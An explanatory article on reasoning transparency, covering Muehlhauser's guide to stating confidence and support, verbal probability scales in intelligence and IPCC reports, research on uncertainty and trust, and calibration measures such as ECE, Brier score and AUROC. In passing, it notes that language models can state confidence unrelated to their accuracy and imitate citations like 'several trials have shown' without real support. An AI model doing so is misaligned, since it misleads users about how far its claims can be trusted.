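# Reasoning transparency in AI systems: how models and research reports can show their confidence and reasoning

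## What does it mean to show readers how confident you are and why?

Reasoning transparency is the practice of writing so that readers can tell how confident the author is in each major claim, what supports it and which considerations matter most. Confidence is how probable the author thinks a claim is, expressed in numbers or words. Support is whatever the claim rests on, such as a study the author read closely or only skimmed, an expert's opinion or an intuition. Research analysts developed the idea for their own reports, and it now also applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write fluently and often sound as sure of false statements as of true ones.

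The best-known guide to the practice is one that Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. He starts from the question a reader brings to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, the reader needs to know whether the author chose the evidence fairly, how well the author knows the field, what shortcuts the research took, how sure the author is of each substantive claim and on what grounds, and what would change the author's mind. Muehlhauser makes three main recommendations:

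- Open with a summary of the key takeaways, each with a link to the passage that argues for it.
- Indicate throughout which considerations matter most to those takeaways.
- Indicate throughout how confident you are in the major claims and what support you have for them.

Authors easily forget to say which evidence mattered most to their conclusions. Muehlhauser criticizes his own earlier report on carbohydrates and obesity for not making clear that evidence from randomized controlled trials carried the most weight in his conclusion. A reader who doubted other evidence in the report could not tell whether that doubt affected the conclusion. Muehlhauser bases all this advice on his own experience and cites no experiment on whether readers of documents that follow it update their beliefs better.

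### From "plausible" to a 70% interval

Muehlhauser matches how precisely he states his confidence to how much a claim matters and how much work supports it, so the guide does not ask for a number on every claim. Words take little effort, but readers interpret them differently, and numbers take more effort. His examples range from single words to the output of a statistical model. He uses GiveWell, a charity evaluator that documents nearly every claim in its reviews, as an example of transparency that takes more effort than most authors should spend.

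| Wording | Claim | Reason for that degree of precision |
|---|---|---|
| "plausibly" | Cognitive behavioural therapy is the most common behavioural treatment for insomnia in clinics | One to three hours of research could have firmed this up, but the report did not depend on it |
| "seems likely" | Regular, high-quality sleep matters for performance and well-being | He meant a probability above 50% and had not examined the evidence in detail |
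| "seems to be" | Authority over medical ethics passed from doctors to bioethicists, largely because doctors neglected the subject | A major takeaway, but one from a quick and shallow study of the history |
| A 70% interval of 10 to 120 years | Time until machines can do most human professions as well as a typical person | The report's conclusion, so worth a number, which he labels "unstable and uncertain" |
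| 0.70% per decade, with a 95% interval of 0.0 to 11.6% | A solar storm like the one of 1859 | David Roodman's statistical model produced the figures |

A 70% interval is a range that, in the author's judgement, has a 70% chance of containing the true value.

Writers can also describe their confidence in words and add numbers to make it precise. In *Behavioral Treatments for Insomnia*, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews (papers that gather all the studies on a question) and thought the list "fairly complete". He explained in a footnote that he meant he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews that appeared online before October 2015 and included at least five randomized trials of an insomnia treatment.

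The footnote turns "fairly complete" into a claim that another person can check. Finding five more such reviews would show that the statement was false, but not that 70% was a bad estimate, because about 30% of statements made at that confidence level should turn out false. Readers would need to check many such statements to judge whether the author's percentages deserve trust. In the footnotes on the Open Philanthropy site, Muehlhauser explains that such statements took him much less time than a full account of every search and every paper. He also warns that, although he had trained in estimating probabilities and seemed to do well on trivia questions, he did not know whether the skill carried over to claims about a research literature.

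### Kinds of support

Muehlhauser lists 18 kinds of support a claim can have. Several describe both how closely the author examined a set of studies, from a careful examination to a shallow skim, and how qualified the author feels to assess them. The list also separates verifiable facts by whether the author can easily provide a source, and expert opinion by whether the author can evaluate it. Arguments may be simple or complex, and may seem strong or questionable. Other kinds of support include a detailed analysis the author wrote earlier, consequences of other supported claims, vague impressions, general intuitions about how the world works, and a source the author remembers trusting but can no longer name. An author can make a claim with any of these kinds of support, but if the author doesn't say which, readers can't tell whether the claim is based on a close reading or a hunch.

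A writer can often show confidence and the reason for it in a few words. Muehlhauser's insomnia report discusses actigraphy, in which a watch-like device records movement overnight and an algorithm infers when the wearer slept. He writes "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before saying that actigraphy correlates well with polysomnography, the recording of brain activity, eye movement and muscle tone that sleep researchers treat as the gold standard. He had taken the claim from a review and had not looked at the primary studies, so the phrase lets readers see that the claim is secondhand and unchecked. He remarks that one would rarely find such a phrase in a scientific paper.

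The original sentence went on to say that the correlation holds in healthy subjects and that agreement is lower in patients with insomnia. Muehlhauser left this condition out when he quoted the sentence in his 2017 guide, though it is more useful to a report about insomnia than the hedge he kept.

In the same report, Muehlhauser found no strong evidence that the standard behavioural treatments work a month or more after they end. He still suggests two of them to people who ask him about insomnia, and says he does so on intuition and because they are usually cheap to try.

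### Probability and robustness

The probability of a claim is separate from the strength of the evidence behind that estimate, and one can rise while the other falls. When Roodman revised his storm forecast, he judged a great storm more likely but was less sure of the probability. His best estimate roughly doubled, from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade, and his 95% interval grew almost threefold, from 0.0–4.0% to 0.0–11.6%.

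Muehlhauser's guide also quotes a forecast that gives both a probability and its robustness. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Transformative AI here means AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Robustness refers to the estimate that a maximally thorough investigation would produce. Karnofsky was fairly, but not highly, confident that such an investigation would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more.

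Let *p* be the probability that an author gives today, and *q* the probability that they would give after a thorough investigation. The author does not know *q* yet, but if their beliefs are consistent, *p* equals the average of the values that *q* might take, weighted by how likely each one is (*p* = E[*q*]). An estimate is robust when those values are close together.

Suppose two authors both put a claim at 10%. One expects that more work would leave the figure between 8% and 12%. The other sees a nine in ten chance that more work would lower it to 1% and a one in ten chance that it would raise it to 91%, which still averages to 10% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%). The difference doesn't matter to someone who has to bet on the claim today, but it matters a lot to a reader deciding whether to spend a month on the question or how far one new study should change their estimate.

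Karnofsky also explained that his support consisted of a large number of undocumented conversations, above all with three technical advisers. He described them as close friends, relatively junior and not a representative sample of researchers. Readers who put little weight on informal conversations can discount his view accordingly. Unlike the footnote about missing reviews, however, his statement of robustness can never be checked, because nobody will ever carry out the maximally thorough investigation whose findings it predicts.

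### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. It takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and 4% to everything else. A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds of sampling.

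Because a model samples its output, it can give different answers to the same question. Intrinsic confidence is how settled the model is on an answer, usually estimated by asking the question repeatedly and measuring the share of answers that agree. Verbalized confidence is the confidence the model states in its output, as a number or in words. A model that writes "I am 90% sure" generates the "90" like any other token, and nothing in that process guarantees that 90% of its sampled answers would agree.

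The probability of a token is different from confidence in a claim. A model asked for Australia's capital may split its probability between answers that start with "Canberra" and answers that start with "The capital is Canberra". Neither first word then gets a high probability, although both answers make the same claim.

Developers set the numbers in the network through training. Pre-training runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers to give more probability to each token that actually came next. The model learns facts this way, along with the tone in which people state them. Developers then have people compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, receives a score and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The score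 may come from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is correct.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Each step becomes part of the network's input for the next token, so a written intermediate result can change the answer.

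### What "showing your reasoning" can mean

Suppose a user uploads two loan contracts, and a model answers that loan A is cheaper than loan B. The user then asks the model to show its reasoning. That request could mean three things.

- Stating the support. The model says what the claim rests on: the interest rates come from the two contracts, and the date of early repayment is a guess.
- Narrating the steps. The model writes out the arithmetic, either in its chain of thought or in an explanation afterwards.
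- Exposing the computation. Somebody examines the numbers inside the network as it produced the answer and works out which of them made a difference. The user cannot get this from the model's text, and researchers need special tools for it.

In his guide, Muehlhauser mostly asks authors to state what supports their claims, and treats describing the research process as one good way to do that. Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, uses AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, to show how much a system's computation can differ from steps that people can follow. One part searches through possible continuations of the game, and anyone can lay out its reasoning as a sequence of board positions. The other part is a neural network, whose calculation does not come in steps that a Go player would recognise.

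People have a version of this problem too. In a report on consciousness, Muehlhauser gave his probabilities that various animals are conscious and a table comparing the animals on four factors. He explains that he produced the probabilities by intuition, then reflected on what seemed to have influenced him, and then filled in the table. Without this explanation, a reader would naturally assume that he had combined the factors to get the probabilities. He adds that he has limited access to why his brain produced those numbers.

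Saying what supports a claim is harder for a language model than for a person. Muehlhauser's list is written for authors who know whether they read a study or skimmed it, but pre-training changes the network slightly with each batch of text and keeps no record of which passage taught it which fact. The model can quote the relevant lines from a document in the prompt or one found by a web search, and the user can compare them with the original. When the model answers from training alone, a phrase like "several trials have shown" may only imitate how papers sound, without referring to any particular trial.

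### Calibration, discrimination and hedging

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims are true. If an author is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they put at 70% are true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An author or a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is nil because the figure doesn't help readers find the 30 errors. If it instead states 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one, its confidence separates the two perfectly. It is still poorly calibrated, and a reader who trusts the answers marked 90% will be wrong every time. Anyone who noticed this pattern could relabel the figures to make them useful, but relabeling a constant 70% would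 not help identify the errors.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Advice on science writing in the UBC Wiki shows that a sentence about how cells invade tissue becomes much easier to refute without its hedge. Hedges therefore protect authors, but they help readers only if they mark the claims that are more likely to be wrong. Hedging every sentence is no better for sorting true claims from false ones than giving every claim the same 70% confidence. A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know".

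### One sentence, rewritten

Muehlhauser used "Supposedly" to mark a claim close to "wrist actigraphy accurately measures sleep", and later work lets a writer be more precise. In *Comparison and Validation of Actigraphy Algorithms Using a Large Community Dataset*, Panesar, Vichare and colleagues (2025) tested five standard algorithms against one night of polysomnography in 1,440 adults with an average age of 69. The algorithms correctly classified 78–80% of minutes as sleep or wakefulness. Participants were asleep for about 55% of the minutes, so labelling every minute as sleep would have been right about 55% of the time. Agreement was moderate after allowing for chance, and every algorithm gave a biased figure for total sleep time.

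Much of the trouble lies in detecting wakefulness. Earlier comparisons, summarised in *Estimating sleep duration*, a study of actigraphy against laboratory recordings, found that two common algorithms caught 91–96% of sleep but only 34–47% of wakefulness. The likely reason is that people lie still while they try to fall asleep. An author who had read both papers might replace the flat sentence with this:

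> In older adults, wrist actigraphy very probably (95%) correctly classifies about four in every five minutes as sleep or wakefulness. I base this on a close reading of one large study. Actigraphy probably (80%) overstates sleep in people who lie awake, as many with insomnia do. For this, I rely on a summary of earlier studies, which I have not checked.

The percentages are the imagined author's judgement, not the result of a formula, but they still make the new version more useful to readers. Someone planning a study of older people's sleep learns roughly how much error to expect. Someone studying insomnia learns that the claim they most need has the weaker support, and knows to look up the earlier studies before buying the devices. If those studies turn out to be poor, the reader need only discard the second half of the passage. The new version takes more than fifty words instead of five,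 which is a good reason to keep this treatment for the claims that a conclusion depends on.

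## Why do most research papers say little about their authors' confidence?

Research papers contain plenty of information about uncertainty, but they rarely give the author's own probability that the main conclusions are true. Muehlhauser observes that many papers say little about how confident their authors are in different claims, and that some cite whole books without giving a page number. He also credits scientists with habits that help readers judge a result, such as methods sections, open data and pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before collecting the data). An author can follow all these habits without saying how likely the conclusion is to be true.

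### What papers report instead

A methods section describes what the researchers did. Specialists can use it to form their own view of the result, but they can't learn from it what the author believes, and other readers may not be able to use it at all.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Readers can easily mistake it for the probability that the effect isn't real, which also depends on how plausible the effect was before the study. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests give a positive result for 80% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones. The researchers get 80 correct positive results and 45 incorrect ones, so a positive result has a 64% chance of being correct. If 500 of the hypotheses had been true, the same tests would have produced 400 correct positives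 and 25 incorrect ones, and the chance would have been 94%. Papers could report all of these results as "p < 0.05". An author usually has some idea of how plausible the hypothesis was, but a standard paper has no section for stating this.

Error bars often show a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples if the statistical assumptions hold. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) includes an official estimate that UK unemployment fell by 119,000 in the year to early 2019, give or take 96,000. That range accounts for chance in who took part in the survey, but not for people who misreport whether they are looking for work, and it doesn't explain why unemployment fell.

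Authors come closer to reasoning transparency in a limitations section, where they list what could be wrong with the study, but they seldom say how much each problem matters. "Our sample was small" might mean that the authors' confidence fell from 95% to 90%, or from 95% to 55%.

The reported statistics also often apply to a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Suppose users of an app fall asleep six minutes sooner in a trial, with a p-value of 0.03, and the paper concludes that the app "can improve sleep". The p-value applies only to the six-minute difference in that trial. The author may be much less sure that the benefit would last or appear in other people.

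### Why authors leave their confidence out

Documenting the support for every claim takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser's example is GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds mosquito nets. The review has 125 endnotes, most of which support a particular claim with a quotation from a paper, a link to spreadsheet calculations, or a passage from a written summary of an expert interview. GiveWell also archived copies of most of its sources, listed the questions it had not resolved, and wrote a separate summary of the evidence on nets.

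Convention seems to matter as well as effort, because some of the most useful signals take only a few sentences to write. In one footnote, Muehlhauser told readers that he had not closely evaluated any of the sources behind his distrust of self-reported sleep, and that he might change his mind once he had. In his report on consciousness, he warned that he held his four main assumptions before he began, so readers should not treat them as findings of the investigation. He would not expect to find the footnote or his "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" in a journal article.

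Authors may also expect readers to punish them for admitting doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research showing that journalists regularly leave scientific uncertainty out of their stories and that doctors are reluctant to discuss it with patients. A report by the US National Academies warned that people may take uncertainty as a sign of poor science. Intelligence officials had the same worry. In *If the Weatherman Can*, Marchio (2014) recounts that Richard Helms, then the head of US intelligence, accepted in 1971 that his analysts deserved criticism for failing to acknowledge uncertainty, but added that readers are seldom grateful when analysts do acknowledge it.

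Journal reviewers probably also discourage authors from stating their confidence. An author who reports 60% confidence in the main conclusion gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper, while one who writes "our results suggest" commits to very little. Training can put related pressure on language models to sound sure.

### Intelligence agencies: from Kent's chart to ICD 203

Some fields have adopted rules for expressing confidence. One of the earliest attempts began with a misunderstanding, which Sherman Kent described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Kent sat on the board that oversaw US national intelligence estimates. In March 1951 the board approved an estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official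 because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to assign odds to words. They began with 11 phrases but cut the list to five because they decided their evidence could not justify such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They kept "possible" for events whose odds an analyst could not estimate, and ruled out variants such as "serious possibility" and "just possible".

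Their chart leaves out probabilities between 12% and 20%. Kent also defined "unlikely" inconsistently, telling readers it meant about a one in four chance but listing it as a synonym of "probably not", which the chart puts at 30%. Some colleagues resisted Kent, who called them "poets" and himself and his allies "mathematicians". He eventually gave up on getting the chart into every estimate.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, later printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. According to Marchio, in January 1976 it also began a trial in which analysts put percentages on their judgements and graded their confidence in the source material as A, B or C. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Only 128 replied, probably those who cared most about the question. A majority liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. The agency dropped the letters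 and kept the percentages at least until August 1977.

Marchio hasn't found a definitive reason why the practice ended, but he thinks it ended in large part because the officials who had pushed for it left. Demand was also weak. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for one study mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow.

The question of how intelligence reports should express confidence came up again after the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty, and a directive, ICD 203, followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies,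 replaced it with a new version, *Analytic Standards* (2015). This version sets out seven bands of probability, each with two permitted terms, such as "likely" and "probable" for 55–80%.

Analysts must also explain the basis for their uncertainty, and they may not put a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence. A confidence level describes the strength of the sources and reasoning, which is closer to what Karnofsky called robustness than to a probability. An analyst might write that a coup is unlikely, then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one source.

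The directive does not define high, moderate and low confidence. Marchio reproduces definitions that accompanied earlier national estimates. High confidence generally meant high-quality information or a question that allowed a solid judgement, moderate confidence meant plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence meant questionable or fragmentary information. Two analysts with the same evidence could still choose different levels.

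People may not use a confidence scale even when rules call for it. In an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, one writer claims that analysts rarely consult the ICD 203 scale and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. The writer says analysts often do their best work in a quick email or phone call to a policymaker. This is one person's impression, not a measurement of how often analysts use the scale.

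### Climate science: two separate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also separates probability from the strength of the evidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told author teams to work in steps:

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Describe in the chapter how the team reached these ratings, in what the guidance calls a "traceable account".
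2. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, report only those ratings.
3. If the evidence or agreement is stronger, give a level of confidence where possible, from very low to very high. Readers should not interpret this level as a probability.
4. If the team can estimate a probability, and its confidence is high or very high, state the likelihood. The confidence level may then go unstated.

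Only a reader who knows these rules can infer from "very likely" alone that the authors considered the evidence strong. The guidance also lets teams give different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement.

Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that team members write down their own estimates of uncertainty before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. This precaution would have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board.

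The three systems assign different probabilities to similar words. Kent's ranges below come from adding and subtracting his "give or take" figures.

| Judgement | Kent | ODNI | IPCC guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely | No separate band | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | Probable: 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
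| Even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Probably not: 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | No separate band | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Nearly impossible | Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in a US intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so a finding with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and "likely" alone sets only a minimum. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy" and prefer an exact range, such as 90–95%, when authors have enough information to give one. Even with a shared table, readers may still interpret the words differently from how the authors meant them.

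### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Van der Bles and colleagues tested this. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with a number from an official report, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the number. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range could be due to chance.

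The researchers then combined four experiments with 4,249 participants in total. Ranges had a small effect on trust in the number, lowering it by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with the sentence (0.21). One of the experiments used immigration figures, and people with negative and positive views of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

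They also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered questions about it. Some saw the rate given as 3.9%, others as an estimated 3.9%, and others as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers' trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not differ detectably between versions.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later found similar effects in a larger and more varied sample of 10,519 people in 12 countries, surveyed early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence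 clearly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

In one study that Kerr and colleagues cite, however, people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. Kerr and colleagues found no such loss of trust in their own experiment with 2,309 people in the UK, which included a forecast of deaths. But they asked about trust in the producers of the number, not in scientists in general. They also found no case in which admitting uncertainty raised trust.

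An average can hide opposite reactions to stated uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that in one set of studies, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Who admits the uncertainty may matter too. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated scientists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists acknowledged the limitations of their own studies.

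On this evidence, authors have little reason to fear reporting ranges and somewhat more reason to avoid vague disclaimers. A small loss of trust in the number is not necessarily bad, since readers who assumed it was exact should trust it less once they learn that it isn't.

More worryingly, readers paid little attention to how wide the range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it, perceived uncertainty did not change significantly. Adding the word "estimated" had no detectable effect either. These experiments also concern official statistics, mostly with ranges from a survey or a statistical model. They did not test statements such as "I am 70% confident in this conclusion", so the findings may not carry over to the kind Muehlhauser recommends.

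### Do numbers mislead when they rest on intuition?

One of Kent's "poets" accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". Analysts in the DIA trial similarly worried that some readers might see a percentage as more precise than an analyst's hunch could justify. The worry is reasonable, because a reader who sees only "70%" can't tell whether it came from a thousand past cases or from a hunch.

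Muehlhauser deals with this by giving a number and admitting where it came from. He guessed that developing a better way to measure sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million, then added that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. "Not very expensive" would have rested on the same memories and been less clear, since one reader might have imagined $100,000 and another $50 million. The weakness of this approach is that others can quote the figure without the warning.

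The IPCC withholds probabilities when the evidence is weak. This avoids false precision, but policymakers who have to act anyway must then estimate the probability themselves, usually with less knowledge than the authors. When a decision depends on a claim, a rough probability with a plain explanation of where it came from seems more useful than none.

Intuitive numbers also need a record of past accuracy. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst during the 1970s, told Marchio that percentages did not always work well, partly because the agency did not consistently track whether its judgements were accurate. In 2011 the US National Research Council argued for using numbers because analysts cannot evaluate their accuracy over time without them.

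### Confidence statements in recent AI reports

Some AI organisations now state in their reports how confident they are. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a post in June 2026 on the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave three figures and stated that none of them was robust. Readers can infer that they shouldn't base a forecast on any one of them, and that better measurement could change the answer considerably. They can't tell from the statement alone which figure METR finds most plausible, or how likely the true value is to lie outside all three.

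Anthropic publishes system cards that describe the testing and risks of its models. In its 2026 cards, it rated the overall risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend, as "very low" in July and "low" in September. Readers can see that Anthropic's assessment got worse, but they can't tell by how much from the words alone, which would fit a rise from 0.1% to 1% as well as one from 1% to 2%. They also can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the assessors became less sure that the models were safe. ODNI asks intelligence analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning changed a major judgement, and readers of system cards need the same explanation to interpret a new rating.

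### Rating reports for transparency

Reviewers can grade reports on transparency. ODNI requires every US intelligence agency to evaluate its reports against the standards in ICD 203, which include describing sources, explaining uncertainty and separating evidence from assumptions. But these qualities are difficult to score. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, Van Gelder (2019) questions whether the official rating scale is reliable (different raters would give a report the same score) and valid (a high score means better analysis). He also asks whether combining the ratings into one overall score makes sense.

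The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research, asks them to rate "reasoning transparency". Evaluators also give uncertainty intervals to show how sure they are of their own judgements, according to the organisation's grant proposal, *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*. Each set of two evaluations costs about $1,700, and The Unjournal wants to find out whether language models could do some of the work. In a pilot with 55 papers, ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro correlated moderately with the experts' ratings, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 depending on the quality rated. The Unjournal calls these results preliminary and cautions that the experts' ratings are not a ground truth about research quality.

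## How can anyone check whether stated confidence is accurate?

As with Muehlhauser's footnote about missing reviews, one false claim doesn't show that the author's stated confidence was too high, unless that confidence was 100%.

A set of claims is a much better test of stated confidence than a single claim. If an author gives 90% confidence to each of 100 claims and only 80 are true, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a calibrated author would get 80 or fewer right in only about one in 500 such sets. That figure assumes the claims are independent. If they all rest on one assumption, they may be true or false together, and the set is then hardly a better test than a single claim.

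A checker needs to know how confident the author was in each claim and whether the claim was true. If the author wrote "likely", the checker must choose a number for it, which could be anything from 55% to 80% on the US intelligence scale. Many standard tests for language models have short answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, so developers could easily score confidence too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed technical reports for nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

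### Comparing confidence with the share of true claims

Suppose Ada, an imaginary analyst, makes ten claims. She gives five of them 90% and the other five 60%.

| Ada's confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram shows this table as a graph, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated author's points lie on the diagonal. Both of Ada's points lie below it, which means she was overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean she was underconfident.

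Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *N* is the total number of claims, *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*, *a*ₖ is the share of those claims that are true, and *c*ₖ is the group's average confidence. Ada's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. When authors or models use many different percentages, the checker groups similar ones, such as everything from 80% to 90%.

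ECE does not show whether the author was overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus the share of right answers. For Ada this is 75% − 60%, or 15 points of overconfidence. An author who is overconfident about some claims and underconfident about others could score zero on this measure, so it can't replace ECE.

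### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The confidence in claim *i* is *p*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Each of Ada's true claims at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and the false one adds 0.81. At 60%, each true claim adds 0.16 and each false one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, which divided by her ten claims gives a Brier score of 0.225.

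The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that authors get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose an author believes a claim has probability *q* but states *p*. The expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The author can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%.

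Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between confidence and outcome. Someone who is right 70% of the time would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do best to claim certainty.

The same algebra can split a Brier score into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split for claims in groups. Let *p*ₖ be the confidence stated for group *k*, *q*ₖ the share of that group that is true, *w*ₖ the group's share of all claims, and *ȳ* the share of all claims that are true. In each group, the average score is (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ), which gives 0.17 for Ada's 90% claims and 0.28 for her 60% claims. Averaging over the groups and rearranging the second term gives:

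Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)
0.225 = 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24

- Miscalibration (0.025) is the mean squared gap between Ada's confidence and the share of true claims. Many papers call this term "reliability", although a lower value is better.
- Resolution (0.04) measures how far the groups differ from the overall share of true claims. It improves the score because Ada's 90% claims really were true more often than her 60% claims.
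- Base uncertainty (0.24) depends only on the overall share of true claims. It is highest when half of them are true.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests testing whether forecasts are useful by checking that their resolution is larger than their miscalibration. Ada's forecasts pass this test by a small margin.

### An author who always says 60%

Ben makes the same ten claims as Ada but states 60% confidence in each. Six of the ten are true, so his ECE is 0, but his confidence ratings don't discriminate between true and false claims.

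AUROC puts a number on discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong prediction at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = Pr(*c*⁺ > *c*⁻) + ½ Pr(*c*⁺ = *c*⁻)

Here *c*⁺ is the confidence in the right prediction and *c*⁻ the confidence in the wrong one. Ada made six true claims and four false ones, which makes 24 pairs. The true claim has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the false claim has higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so her AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 17/24, or about 0.71. All of Ben's pairs tie, so his AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

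| Author | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| Ben, who always says 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Ada, if she had said 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

Ben has the better ECE, but Ada is more informative and has the better Brier score. The last row shows what a reader gains by using Ada's record to read her 90% as 80% and her 60% as 40%.

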